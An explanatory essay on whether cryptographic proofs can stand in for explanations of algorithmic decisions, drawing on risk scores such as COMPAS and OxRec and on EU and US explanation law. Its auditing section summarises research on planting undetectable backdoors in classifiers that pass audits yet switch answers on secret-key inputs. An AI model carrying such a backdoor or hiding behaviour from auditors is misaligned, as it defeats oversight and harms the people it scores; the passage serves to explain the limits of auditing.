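# Can cryptographic proofs replace explanations of machine-learning decisions?

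## What does it mean to verify a decision without explaining it?

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from past cases instead of following one written by a programmer. Courts, lenders and public agencies use such systems, along with older statistical scores, to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial or a borrower will repay a loan. People assessed by these systems often cannot find out how a result came about. The usual remedy is an explanation, an account of why a system gave a particular output, in terms a person can understand and use. Cryptographers offer a different kind of assurance, a proof that a computer carried out a stated calculation correctly, which works even when parts of the calculation stay secret. Whether such a proof could replace an explanation depends on what the explanation was for, and a small example helps to distinguish the purposes.

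### An invented risk score

Suppose a county court uses this score to advise judges on whether to release people before trial. Anyone with 10 points or more counts as high risk.

| Fact | Points | One defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Each prior arrest | 3 | two arrests: 6 |
| Under 25 | 2 | yes: 2 |
| A missed court date | 4 | yes: 4 |
| Total | high risk from 10 | 12, high risk |

The numbers are made up, but real scores look much like this. One is the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score for American courts. *How the PSA Works*, the official guide from the American pretrial-reform project APPR, lists nine factors, including age, earlier convictions and missed court dates, and shows how the points add up to scores from 1 to 6. Learning algorithms can produce such scores too. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes one with five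 lines, each adding or subtracting one point for age or past arrests. Its totals range from −1, which means an 11.9% chance of arrest within three years of release, to 4, which means a 95.3% chance.

### Four things to hand the defendant

The defendant with 12 points hears only the words "high risk" and objects. Four people might respond, each with something different in hand.

The engineer who built the score brings the code. This is disclosure: handing over the code, weights or data of a system for inspection. Here the code is one line of arithmetic, and a defence lawyer can redo it on paper. The lawyer can also see what the line leaves out. The current charge appears nowhere in it, so a judge who thinks the charge especially grave, or especially trivial, knows that the score has not already counted it. That is a real worry with hidden scores. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts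 use widely, also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. (Disclosure does less for a defendant when the program is long, since most people cannot read code.)

A court officer explains that the defendant's 12 points consist of six for the two arrests, two for age and four for the missed date. This explanation helps the defendant see which facts are worth disputing. If one of the arrests belongs to another person of the same name, the total drops to 9, which is no longer high risk. If a clerk recorded the missed date by mistake, it drops to 8. But if the defendant was wrongly listed as under 25, correcting that removes only 2 points and leaves 10, which is still high risk, so disputing the birth date alone would not change the label. Lawyers use the term "contestation" for showing that the facts, the rule or the reasoning behind a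 decision are wrong.

An audit is a test of a system's behaviour or records by someone other than its operator. An auditor might have run the score on last year's cases and counted how many people labelled high-risk missed a hearing. A court should want to know the result, whether it is favourable or unfavourable to the score. But the result only shows how the score performed across many people, not whether this defendant's two arrests are real.

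A cryptographer proves that the county's fixed formula, applied to this defendant's record, gives 12. The proof verifies the result without having to reveal the formula's point values. It shows the defendant that nobody typed in a number by hand or switched to a harsher formula for this one case. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) calls this ideal procedural regularity, meaning that the authority makes every decision under one rule, which it fixed in advance and applies consistently. This is a substantial protection, but it does not catch the mistaken arrest. If the record lists two arrests, the formula gives 12 and the proof is valid whether or not both arrests belong to the defendant.

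### Secret, complex, or both

Rudin distinguishes two unrelated reasons people call a system a "black box". Its owner may keep it secret, or it may be too complicated for anyone, including its owner, to follow.

COMPAS is opaque only because it is secret. It uses more than 130 factors, but experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks, based on its documentation, that it would be an interpretable model if the company released it. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. The invented score is also interpretable, and would remain so if the county kept the point values secret. Publishing them would then be enough to let people follow the calculation.

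Publishing a deep neural network, by contrast, explains very little about its decisions. Suppose the county replaces its three lines with a network that takes the same inputs and is trained on old case files. Each unit in the network's first layer multiplies the inputs by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The next layer does the same to the first layer's outputs, and so on to the end. Training typically starts from random weights and changes them in tiny steps, in whatever direction reduces the errors on the old cases. Nobody decides that a missed date is worth 4 points. Its effect is spread over many weights and varies with the other inputs, so a missed date might count heavily against a 19-year-old and hardly at all against a 50-year-old.

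The county could post every one of these weights online, and anyone with a computer could then reproduce every score exactly, but they would still have no rule to read. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) already put models with millions of parameters well beyond human-scale understanding, and large models now have billions. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that this is odd by the standards of other sciences. Researchers can read every number in a network without measurement error, change any of them at will and repeat an experiment perfectly, yet they still do not know how the network does what it does. On Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account, an explanation answers a "why" question. The weights alone do not explain a score in this sense, because they only determine what number comes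 out.

People who need reasons for such a model's decisions usually fall back on a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterward. Rudin objects that this explanation cannot match the model everywhere, because if it did, one could use it instead of the model.

Cryptographic proofs were developed to address secrecy. They let an owner keep a model's weights hidden and still give outsiders some assurance about them, but they don't make a complicated model simpler. A proof that a billion-weight network gave the output "high risk" doesn't help the defendant, the judge or the network's own engineers understand the network.

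### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

The assurance rests on two tools. The first, a commitment, is a short string that fixes a piece of data, such as a model's weights, without revealing it, so that nobody can change the data unnoticed. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) compares it to a locked box. The county puts its formula inside, hands over the box and keeps the key. Nobody else can look inside, and the county can no longer swap the contents. A formula this small needs extra protection to stay hidden. If each of the three point values lies between 1 and 10 and the threshold between 1 and 20, a computer could test all 20,000 possible formulas against the published string in moments. A sound commitment scheme therefore mixes in a long random number that the county keeps secret.

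The other tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. In it, a prover who knows a secret tries to convince a verifier that some statement about the secret is true. Three properties define it. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement. Soundness means that a prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false statement, however the prover cheats. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing from the exchange except that the statement is true.

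Bamberger and colleagues adapt a story from the mathematician Ron Aharoni to show that all three can hold at once. A man boasts that he can count the needles on a pine tree at a glance. His friend, a mathematician, lets him look at the tree, pulls off a handful of needles where he cannot see, lets him look again and asks how many she took. If the boast is true, he answers correctly every time, but if it is false, he has to guess, and a few rounds will expose him. She never learns how many needles are on the tree, because he tells her only a number she could have counted in her own hand. In much the same way, cryptographers define a proof as zero-knowledge if the verifier could have produced everything she saw by herself.

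Under the procedure that Bamberger and colleagues recommend, the county would first publish a commitment to its risk-score formula. The county and the defence would then agree on a program that specifies the claim to be checked, in this case that the committed formula gives 12 for this record. Finally, the county's computer would produce the proof, and the defendant's lawyer would run the check. The same procedure applied to a machine-learning model yields a proof of inference, which is a cryptographic proof that a committed model produced a given output from a given input. Researchers have built such proofs for small models, but according to *Beyond Training* (2026), they still require far too much computation for the largest ones.

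The same tools can also prove some of what an auditor would check. A property certificate is a cryptographic proof that a committed model passes a stated test, such as a limit on how far its error rates may differ between two groups. The county could then show that its hidden formula passed the test and that it used the same formula on this defendant.

The proof covers only the specification, which is the statement in the agreed program. Several things can still go wrong when the proof is valid. For instance, the county has to publish one commitment for everybody. If it gave each defendant a separate commitment, it could use a different formula for each, and every proof would still check. Mathematics also cannot show that the committed formula is the one the county's officials approved. Bamberger and colleagues leave that to audits, outside attestation or the threat of a perjury charge.

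Secrets can also leak through statements that are harmless one at a time. Suppose a public defender's office knows which three facts the score uses and has two more clients. One has only a single arrest and scores 3, and the other has only the age factor, being under 25, and scores 2. Our defendant scored 12, so subtracting 6 for two arrests and 2 for age leaves 4 for the missed date. The office now has all the point values, though every proof was zero-knowledge. A county that wanted to protect its formula would do better to prove only that a total is at or above the threshold, though even those answers would narrow down the possible point values over time.

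Some computations need answers from an outside source, such as a doctor's judgment or a laboratory test. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved, in a standard idealised setting, that no zero-knowledge method works for all such computations, but that one does if the source digitally signs each answer. A court clerk who signed arrest records would be such a source. The signature would tie the proof to the official record, but the record could still be wrong.

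### Three claims about replacement

"Can a proof replace an explanation?" runs together three claims, each stronger than the one before.

The mildest claim is that a proof can replace disclosure of the system. Kroll and colleagues and Bamberger and colleagues both argue for something close to this where there is good reason for secrecy. The standard example is a tax authority, because publishing its rule for choosing whom to audit would teach evaders what to avoid. A proof can also establish that a particular program produced the decision, which reading the program cannot. But a person reading the code may notice a fault that nobody had thought to ask about, like the missing charge in the county's score, whereas a proof establishes only the property in its specification. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) go further in *Don't Trust the Process*, arguing that technical verification schemes depend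 on unexamined assumptions about how to turn a problem of governance into a computation, and that dishonest developers can exploit the gaps.

A bolder claim is that a proof can replace the reasons given to one person. If reasons are meant to protect people from arbitrary treatment, a proof of procedural regularity may do that more reliably than an officer's letter. But if they are meant to help the defendant get a wrong arrest struck from the record, a proof that the formula gives 12 does not help, because it does not identify the arrest as the thing to check. The county could also prove that the total would fall below 10 with one fewer arrest. That would help a good deal, but it would give the defendant a reason as well as a proof.

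The boldest claim is that a proof can replace human understanding of the model altogether. If a deep network provably meets every standard of accuracy and fairness that the county sets, perhaps nobody needs to know how it works. That depends on whether the county can write down in advance everything that matters. Rudin describes a medical network that had learned to use the word "portable" in X-ray images, which labels the type of machine, not the patient's anatomy. If the hospital had asked only for proof that the network was accurate on the hospital's own images, it could have received a valid one.

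## Why is it hard to examine a risk score used in a criminal court?

COMPAS, the proprietary score described above, has probably drawn more outside scrutiny than any other risk score in American courts. Northpointe (now Equivant) developed it to help prison and probation departments supervise offenders and plan their treatment. Staff enter information from a person's criminal file and an interview, and the software returns three scores from 1 to 10, for the risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending. Judges later began to see these scores at sentencing. Since then, a defendant, a newsroom and several groups of researchers have tried to find out how good the scores are, and they ran into different obstacles.

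### What Eric Loomis could check

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report that went to the sentencing judge included a COMPAS assessment with high scores on all three risk scales. The report also warned that risk scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison, or for how long. The judge cited the assessment, among other reasons, in ruling out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five of supervision.

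Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, and his appeal reached the Supreme Court of Wisconsin in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). He relied on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, which entitles a defendant to a sentence based on accurate information and to a chance to check that information. Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret and would not disclose how it weighs the factors. Loomis argued that he therefore could not check the score. He also objected that COMPAS judged him by the behaviour of a group and took his sex into account.

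The court answered that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. The report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 earlier arrests, and he could have corrected any that were wrong. But nobody had shown him how each answer affected his score, as the court officer did for the defendant with 12 points, so he could not tell whether a wrongly listed arrest had changed his score by a whole point or by almost nothing.

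The secrecy hampered the court as well. The state believed that COMPAS compares each offender with others of the same sex, while Loomis believed that it counts being male as a risk factor. The court never found out who was right, and held that using sex was acceptable either way because it makes predictions more accurate. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Over her objection, the court had also turned down a brief in which Northpointe offered to discuss the tool's accuracy.

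Loomis lost, without a dissent. The sentencing judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and this counted heavily against him. Under the ruling, Wisconsin judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Nor may it be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence, and every report with a COMPAS score must carry five warnings:

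- Northpointe has kept the weighting of the factors secret.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- Nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring.
- Northpointe did not develop it for sentencing.

A judge who reads these warnings knows to be careful, but not how far to discount a particular score. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law-journal note on the case, argues that the court failed to protect Loomis's right to due process. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in 2017.

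### The dispute over error rates

Seven weeks before the Wisconsin ruling, an American news organisation had published the kind of test that Wisconsin lacked, for a county in Florida. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) did not need the formula. Its reporters got the scores through a public records request and looked up each person's later arrests on the website of the county's court clerk. They could follow 7,214 people for two years, and they counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend. These are their figures for the two largest groups:

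| Outcome within two years | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |

Among people who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

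Northpointe rejected ProPublica's analysis, arguing that a fair score should mean the same thing whoever receives it and that COMPAS did well by this standard. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants went on to reoffend. Both sides counted the same mistakes, the 805 Black and 349 white defendants who received a medium or high score but did not reoffend. ProPublica divided these counts by the number of defendants in each group who did not reoffend, while Northpointe's standard divides them by the number in each group who received a medium or high score.

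A simpler case shows why the two standards conflict. Suppose that there are two groups of 100 people, and that 50 people reoffend in the first group and 20 in the second. In each group, a score flags 80% of the reoffenders, and 80% of the people it flags reoffend. In the first group, it flags 50 people, 40 of them correctly. It therefore wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people who do not reoffend, or 20%. In the second group, it flags 20 people, 16 of them correctly. It therefore wrongly flags 4 of the 80 people who do not reoffend, or only 5%. To raise that figure to 20%, the score would have to wrongly flag 16 people in the second group, and then only half of those flagged there would reoffend.

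The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, wrote down the general relation. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of flagged people who reoffend (the predictive value), and m the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. Then

false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

If the reoffending rate p differs between two groups, a score with the same v and m for both must have different false alarm rates, unless it makes no false alarms or catches nobody. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value for white defendants as for Black defendants, and had missed the same share of reoffenders, the formula shows that its false alarm rate for white defendants would have been 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. Much of the gap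 therefore follows from the difference in reoffending rates, and no adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied both sides completely.

COMPAS could still be biased, because "reoffended" here means "was arrested again." If the police watch one group more closely, that group will have a higher rearrest rate for the same conduct, and no one could tell this from the formula or the scores.

Clerks had mistyped some names and birth dates in the records, so ProPublica matched some scores to the wrong person's history. It found such errors in 3.75% of the 400 cases it checked. ProPublica also made a mistake that went unnoticed for three years. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) showed that ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff correctly to people who had not reoffended but not to those who had, and so kept too many reoffenders. This inflated the reoffending rates and the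 predictive values, though the false alarm rates that had made the headlines were largely unaffected. Barenstein could find the mistake because ProPublica had published its data.

### What the secret formula added

In two studies, COMPAS's secret formula was no more accurate than simpler methods. Justice Abrahamson had already cited one, in which a model using four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) did as well as COMPAS. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid then compared COMPAS with untrained people in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). They took 1,000 of ProPublica's defendants and recruited 400 people online. Each volunteer read short descriptions of 50 defendants, giving age, sex, current charge and criminal record but not race, and guessed whether each would reoffend within two years. The majority guess was right for 67.0% of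 defendants, and COMPAS was right for 65.2%. A formula using only age and number of earlier convictions was right for 66.8% of defendants in the full Florida data, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS.

Dressel and Farid's result about people may not apply to judges, because the volunteers were told after each guess whether it was right, and judges don't get feedback that quickly. Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, found that statistical models had a clearer advantage when people got no such feedback. The two-input formula weakens the case for secrecy more, because if anybody can match COMPAS with two facts from a criminal record, courts lose little accuracy by insisting on an interpretable model.

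Other researchers tried to work out the hidden formula from public data. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* suggests that COMPAS does not depend on age in the linear way that Northpointe had described. After subtracting their estimate of the age effect, the researchers found that the rest of the score need not depend on race, contrary to ProPublica's reading. They also suspected that many scores were miscalculated, an error that can lead to extra years in prison. These findings rest on estimates of a formula that Northpointe could have disclosed.

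### OxRec, a public formula that went wrong

A risk score can be miscalculated for years even when its formula is public. Dutch probation officers were using one such score, OxRec, about 43,500 times a year. Its developers at Oxford University had published the whole formula, including the weights. OxRec combines 13 facts, such as age, sex and drug use, into a probability of reoffending within two years and a label of low, medium or high risk. The results go into reports for prosecutors and courts, and 97 published Dutch judgments mention them. Yet *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), found that the probation service had never calculated the score correctly since introducing it in 2018.

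The service's software swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people outside prison. It also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 in general reoffending, instead of the published 0.571. A third mistake was to treat people who had spent less than six months in prison as if they had not been there. By chance, this did no further harm, because the swap then gave them the right formula.

The service's method also had errors. To avoid discriminating by ethnicity, the service had dropped the question about migrant background and gave everyone 30.75% of its weight. That was the share of migrants among the Swedish prisoners whose records from 2001 to 2009 were used to derive the formula. The software also treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, so people with psychosis got scores that were too low.

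The inspectors found the programming errors by reading the source code, the design documents and the version history, which showed that the errors had been there from the start. To measure the effect, they generated all 2.9 million or so possible combinations of answers and calculated each score twice, once as the developers intended and once as the service did it. For general reoffending the label was wrong in 21% of combinations, about two thirds of the time too low. For violent reoffending it was wrong in about 6%. (These figures count every combination once. Real defendants do not fall evenly across them, so the share of people with a wrong label could be higher or lower.)

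Because the formula was published, the law professor Gijs van Dijck could see from its list of inputs that a neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity, and he pointed this out in print in 2020. But outsiders could not see the swap, which was in the probation service's own software. It was also hard for the officers to notice, because their screens did not show the weights and they had heard in a training podcast that their own judgment was about as reliable as a coin toss.

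Whether a cryptographic proof would have exposed the swap depends on the specification. If the service had committed to its software and proved that every score came from it, all the proofs would have been valid, because it ran the same faulty program on everybody. If it had tried to prove that each score matched the published formula, it would have failed at the first attempt. An ordinary software test against that formula would also have exposed the error, but the inspectors found that the service had too few tests to catch it.

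The Dutch government's response, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), reports that the service corrected the swap in autumn 2025 and paused OxRec on 12 February 2026. It also acknowledges that nobody can now establish whether the wrong labels changed any officer's advice or any sentence. The officers' judgments matched OxRec's label 78% of the time, but no record shows what they would have concluded without it. The service still uses three other scores, STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The inspectors found no errors in that software, but they also found no evidence that anyone had validated STABLE-2007 or ACUTE-2007 on a Dutch population.

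### What deep learning adds

Anyone who has the formula and the inputs for a score like OxRec can recalculate it, but the same access is not much help with the deep networks that police use for facial recognition. Such a network turns a photograph into a list of numbers, often several hundred, and the software ranks the photographs in a database by how close their lists are to the list for the suspect's photograph. Training adjusts the network until pictures of the same person produce similar lists, but no single number need correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as the width of a nose. A defendant therefore has no equivalent of the 12 arrests to check one by one, even with the network's full set of weights.

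In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a facial recognition search returned his photograph as a possible match for a man on surveillance video, and the victim then picked him out of a photo line-up. According to *The New York Times*, he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described, and his phone placed him miles away. Prosecutors dropped the case. People could see that the network had matched the wrong man without understanding how it worked, because an identification concerns a past event and an alibi can refute it. Loomis's risk score concerned crimes he might commit in the future, so he could not use an alibi to refute it.

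Defendants have also had some success getting information about these systems, after years of facing trade-secret claims over other forensic software, such as New York's DNA-matching program. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a robbery defendant details of the facial recognition search that had led to him, including the system's error rates. Loomis had asked for much the same information about COMPAS, but the court responded with a list of warnings instead.

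### Auditing from outside and from inside

Sometimes an owner will let an auditor submit inputs and see the outputs, but nothing else. How much this query access reveals depends on the size of the model. Three made-up people would be enough to recover the point values of the invented county score, just as three real clients were for the public defender's office. A computer can run through all 2.9 million combinations for OxRec, and an auditor who compared the answers with the published formula would have found the errors without seeing the code. But even for tiny photographs of 100 by 100 pixels in 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits, so an auditor of a facial recognition system can only try a sample.

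A sample will show common faults, such as a higher error rate for darker-skinned faces, but it can easily miss faults that are rare or hidden on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows how a dishonest developer can build a classifier that behaves normally on everything an auditor is likely to try, yet changes its answer when someone with a secret key slightly alters the input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an auditor who can only submit inputs and see the outputs cannot find such an altered input in any reasonable time.

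Queries leave other gaps even when nobody cheats. The auditor cannot tell whether the model answering the test questions is the one the court uses, though a commitment and a proof of inference could settle this. The auditor also cannot tell from the answers whether high scores are right, because that requires knowing what people did afterwards. If a judge detains a high-scoring defendant, nobody can learn whether that person would have stayed out of trouble.

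*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need a model's weights, training data and documentation. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which small change to an input would shift the output most, instead of guessing. Retraining the model slightly can reveal behaviour that ordinary queries miss. The Dutch inspectors needed OxRec's version history to learn that it had been wrong since 2018, and its design study to learn that its weights came from data on Swedish prisoners.

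An auditor with full access to a model can still miss problems if the model is too complex to read. For some simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors that an auditor cannot detect even with every weight and all the training data.

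## What explanation does the law require?

An auditor looks for faults in a whole system, but someone refused a loan usually wants an explanation of that one decision. Three European laws now give people a right to such an explanation. American law gives this right to people whom a lender turns down, but has no general equivalent.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading European ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified as CK after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company, found her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment.

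The company told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It then went to court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to tell her nothing more. In 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that the information she had been given did not let her understand how her score had come about. The ruling became final, but the company sent her nothing further, and the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce it, decided that the company had done enough.

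CK challenged the city's decision before a Vienna court. The court noticed that the information the company had sent her, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good, although the assessment behind the operator's refusal had reached the opposite result. On the evidence so far, the company had explained a different calculation from the one that led the operator to refuse her a contract.

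The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed what the company should hand over: the data it had used about CK, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data count the same. To let her check this, the expert also wanted a list of scores the company had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court then asked the Court of Justice what the law required.

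The case concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers had argued for years over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice held that it does, and that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and CK must be able to tell from it which of her data the company used. A company must explain the decision even if its system is complex, so a bank that uses a deep network cannot refuse on the grounds that nobody can follow the network.

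The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be a concise and intelligible enough explanation. In the terms used so far, even complete disclosure does not count as explanation.

The judges suggested that, for a credit profile like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. For the invented county score, one sentence about the effect of a mistaken arrest would be enough, and it would reveal only a little of the formula.

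A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow an Austrian rule that generally denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis*, by contrast, the judges never learned how COMPAS weighed its factors.

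The Vienna court asked, among other questions, whether CK must receive enough information to find out if the explanation is true, that is, whether the decision rested on what the company told her. The Court of Justice did not answer this directly. It said that the explanation must describe what the company "actually applied" and that the company must account for the gap between the two results, but it did not give CK any means of checking the account herself.

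### Who owes the explanation?

The GDPR right covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Credit agencies argued that it did not apply to them because they only calculate scores and somebody else makes the decision.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. The German court hearing her case saw that if SCHUFA had made no decision, it would owe her no explanation, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

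The Court of Justice of the European Union (2023) closed this gap by holding that the score is a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. But if an official treats a score as one factor among several and sometimes departs from it, the GDPR right may not apply.

The new Consumer Credit Directive, in the final text from the Council of the European Union (2023), sets a lower threshold. If a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, the consumer can demand a clear explanation of the assessment, even if a bank employee makes the final decision. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the automated part and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give the lender their own view and ask it to review both the assessment and the decision. Under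 a separate provision, a lender that rejects someone after consulting a credit database must tell them the result, which database it used and what categories of data it considered. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023), so courts have had almost no time to interpret it.

### Police and courts under the AI Act

Neither of these laws would have helped a defendant like Loomis in Europe. The directive concerns loans, and the GDPR does not apply when police and criminal courts investigate, prosecute or punish crimes. A separate EU directive on police data covers this work, but its right of access does not include the logic of an automated decision.

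Article 86 of the EU AI Act fills part of this gap. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The duty falls on the organisation that used the system, not on the company that built it. It applies even if a human makes the decision, whereas under the GDPR a human decision-maker can remove the duty.

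The high-risk systems are listed in Annex III, which according to the law firm DLA Piper includes many systems for law enforcement and the administration of justice. Article 86 covers every category on the list except critical infrastructure, so it applies to systems used by police and courts. However, it does not apply where EU law, or national law that complies with EU law, makes an exception. A government could therefore restrict the right for police investigations.

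The right's starting date is less clear. The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and the amendments in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not change the date for Article 86. They did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for those in Annex III. Most likely, Article 86 already formally applies but covers no systems until then. This is an inference, since the amendments do not address the point.

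Many older systems will stay outside the Act for longer. If a bank's scoring system is on the market before December 2027, the Act will cover it only after its design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. So a court could use a risk score for more than three years from now before it had to give anyone an explanation under Article 86.

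### Reasons and evidence in the United States

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders that turn down a consumer to state their specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, the federal rule that sets out the details, a lender may not simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

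The official commentary on Regulation B describes several ways for a lender that uses a points system to choose which reasons to give. One is to compare the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just qualified. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income, 15 for years in the same job and 2 for past repayments, while people who only just qualified averaged 12, 16 and 20. The shortfalls are 2, 1 and 18, so the lender would name past repayments first. The lender must give the real reasons, even if the applicant cannot see what they have to do with repaying a loan.

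The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may say "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, let alone how many more years would have been enough. CK would get more than this if the Vienna court took up the suggestion to explain how different data would have affected the result. A deep network does not assign separate points to each factor, so a lender that uses one needs another method of finding the real reasons.

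Criminal defendants have no comparable right to a notice of reasons for a risk score. The closest equivalent in federal rulemaking is a proposed rule of evidence. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert must show that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. A party might avoid these tests by presenting a machine's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same four tests to such output, with an exception for simple scientific instruments.

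Rule 707 is not in force. The federal judiciary's rules committee published it for comment in August 2025, and the comment period ended in February 2026. The Supreme Court must send a new rule to Congress by 1 May for it to take effect that December, so Rule 707 could realistically take effect on 1 December 2027 at the earliest, and it may never be adopted.

Even if it does, it will not help people in Loomis's position. The Federal Rules of Evidence do not bind state courts, and federal judges do not have to apply them at sentencing or when deciding bail, which is where risk scores matter most. Rule 707 could make a difference at a federal trial where prosecutors want to use a facial recognition match as evidence.

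The law professor Ashley Deeks argued in *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that judges should demand explanations when machine-learning results come before them, and work out case by case what explanation is sufficient, rather than leave the matter to legislators and companies. A defendant disputing a risk score and a judge reviewing an agency's use of a model need different explanations, and Deeks thinks that rulings on real disputes are a practical way to discover such differences. Companies would then have a reason to build tools that give courts what they need.

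The Wisconsin justices asked how COMPAS worked, got few answers and still allowed judges to use it. Judges who demand an explanation probably need to attach a consequence, such as refusing to consider a score until somebody explains it. They would also need a way to tell a true explanation from one that only sounds plausible. For example, "equal weighting" is easy to understand, but it did not account for the result that kept CK from getting her contract.

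### What the explanations are for

The Court of Justice stated that the main purpose of the GDPR right to an explanation is to help people exercise two other rights, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. The judges reasoned that nobody can do this properly without first understanding the reasons for the decision. The Consumer Credit Directive similarly pairs the explanation with a right to have the lender review its decision.

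In 1976, the US Senate committee that proposed legally requiring lenders to give reasons hoped that rejected applicants would learn where their finances fell short and what to improve. Understanding the reasons can therefore help even applicants who accept that the refusal was correct.

The same committee expected that giving reasons would expose mistakes, because an applicant who learns that a lender relied on wrong information can correct it. In European law, checking the facts is partly a separate right. The Court of Justice said that CK's right to see whether her data were correct comes from the GDPR's general right of access, not from the clause on explaining the logic of a decision. The two rights work best together, since an explanation shows which errors in a long file are worth looking for.

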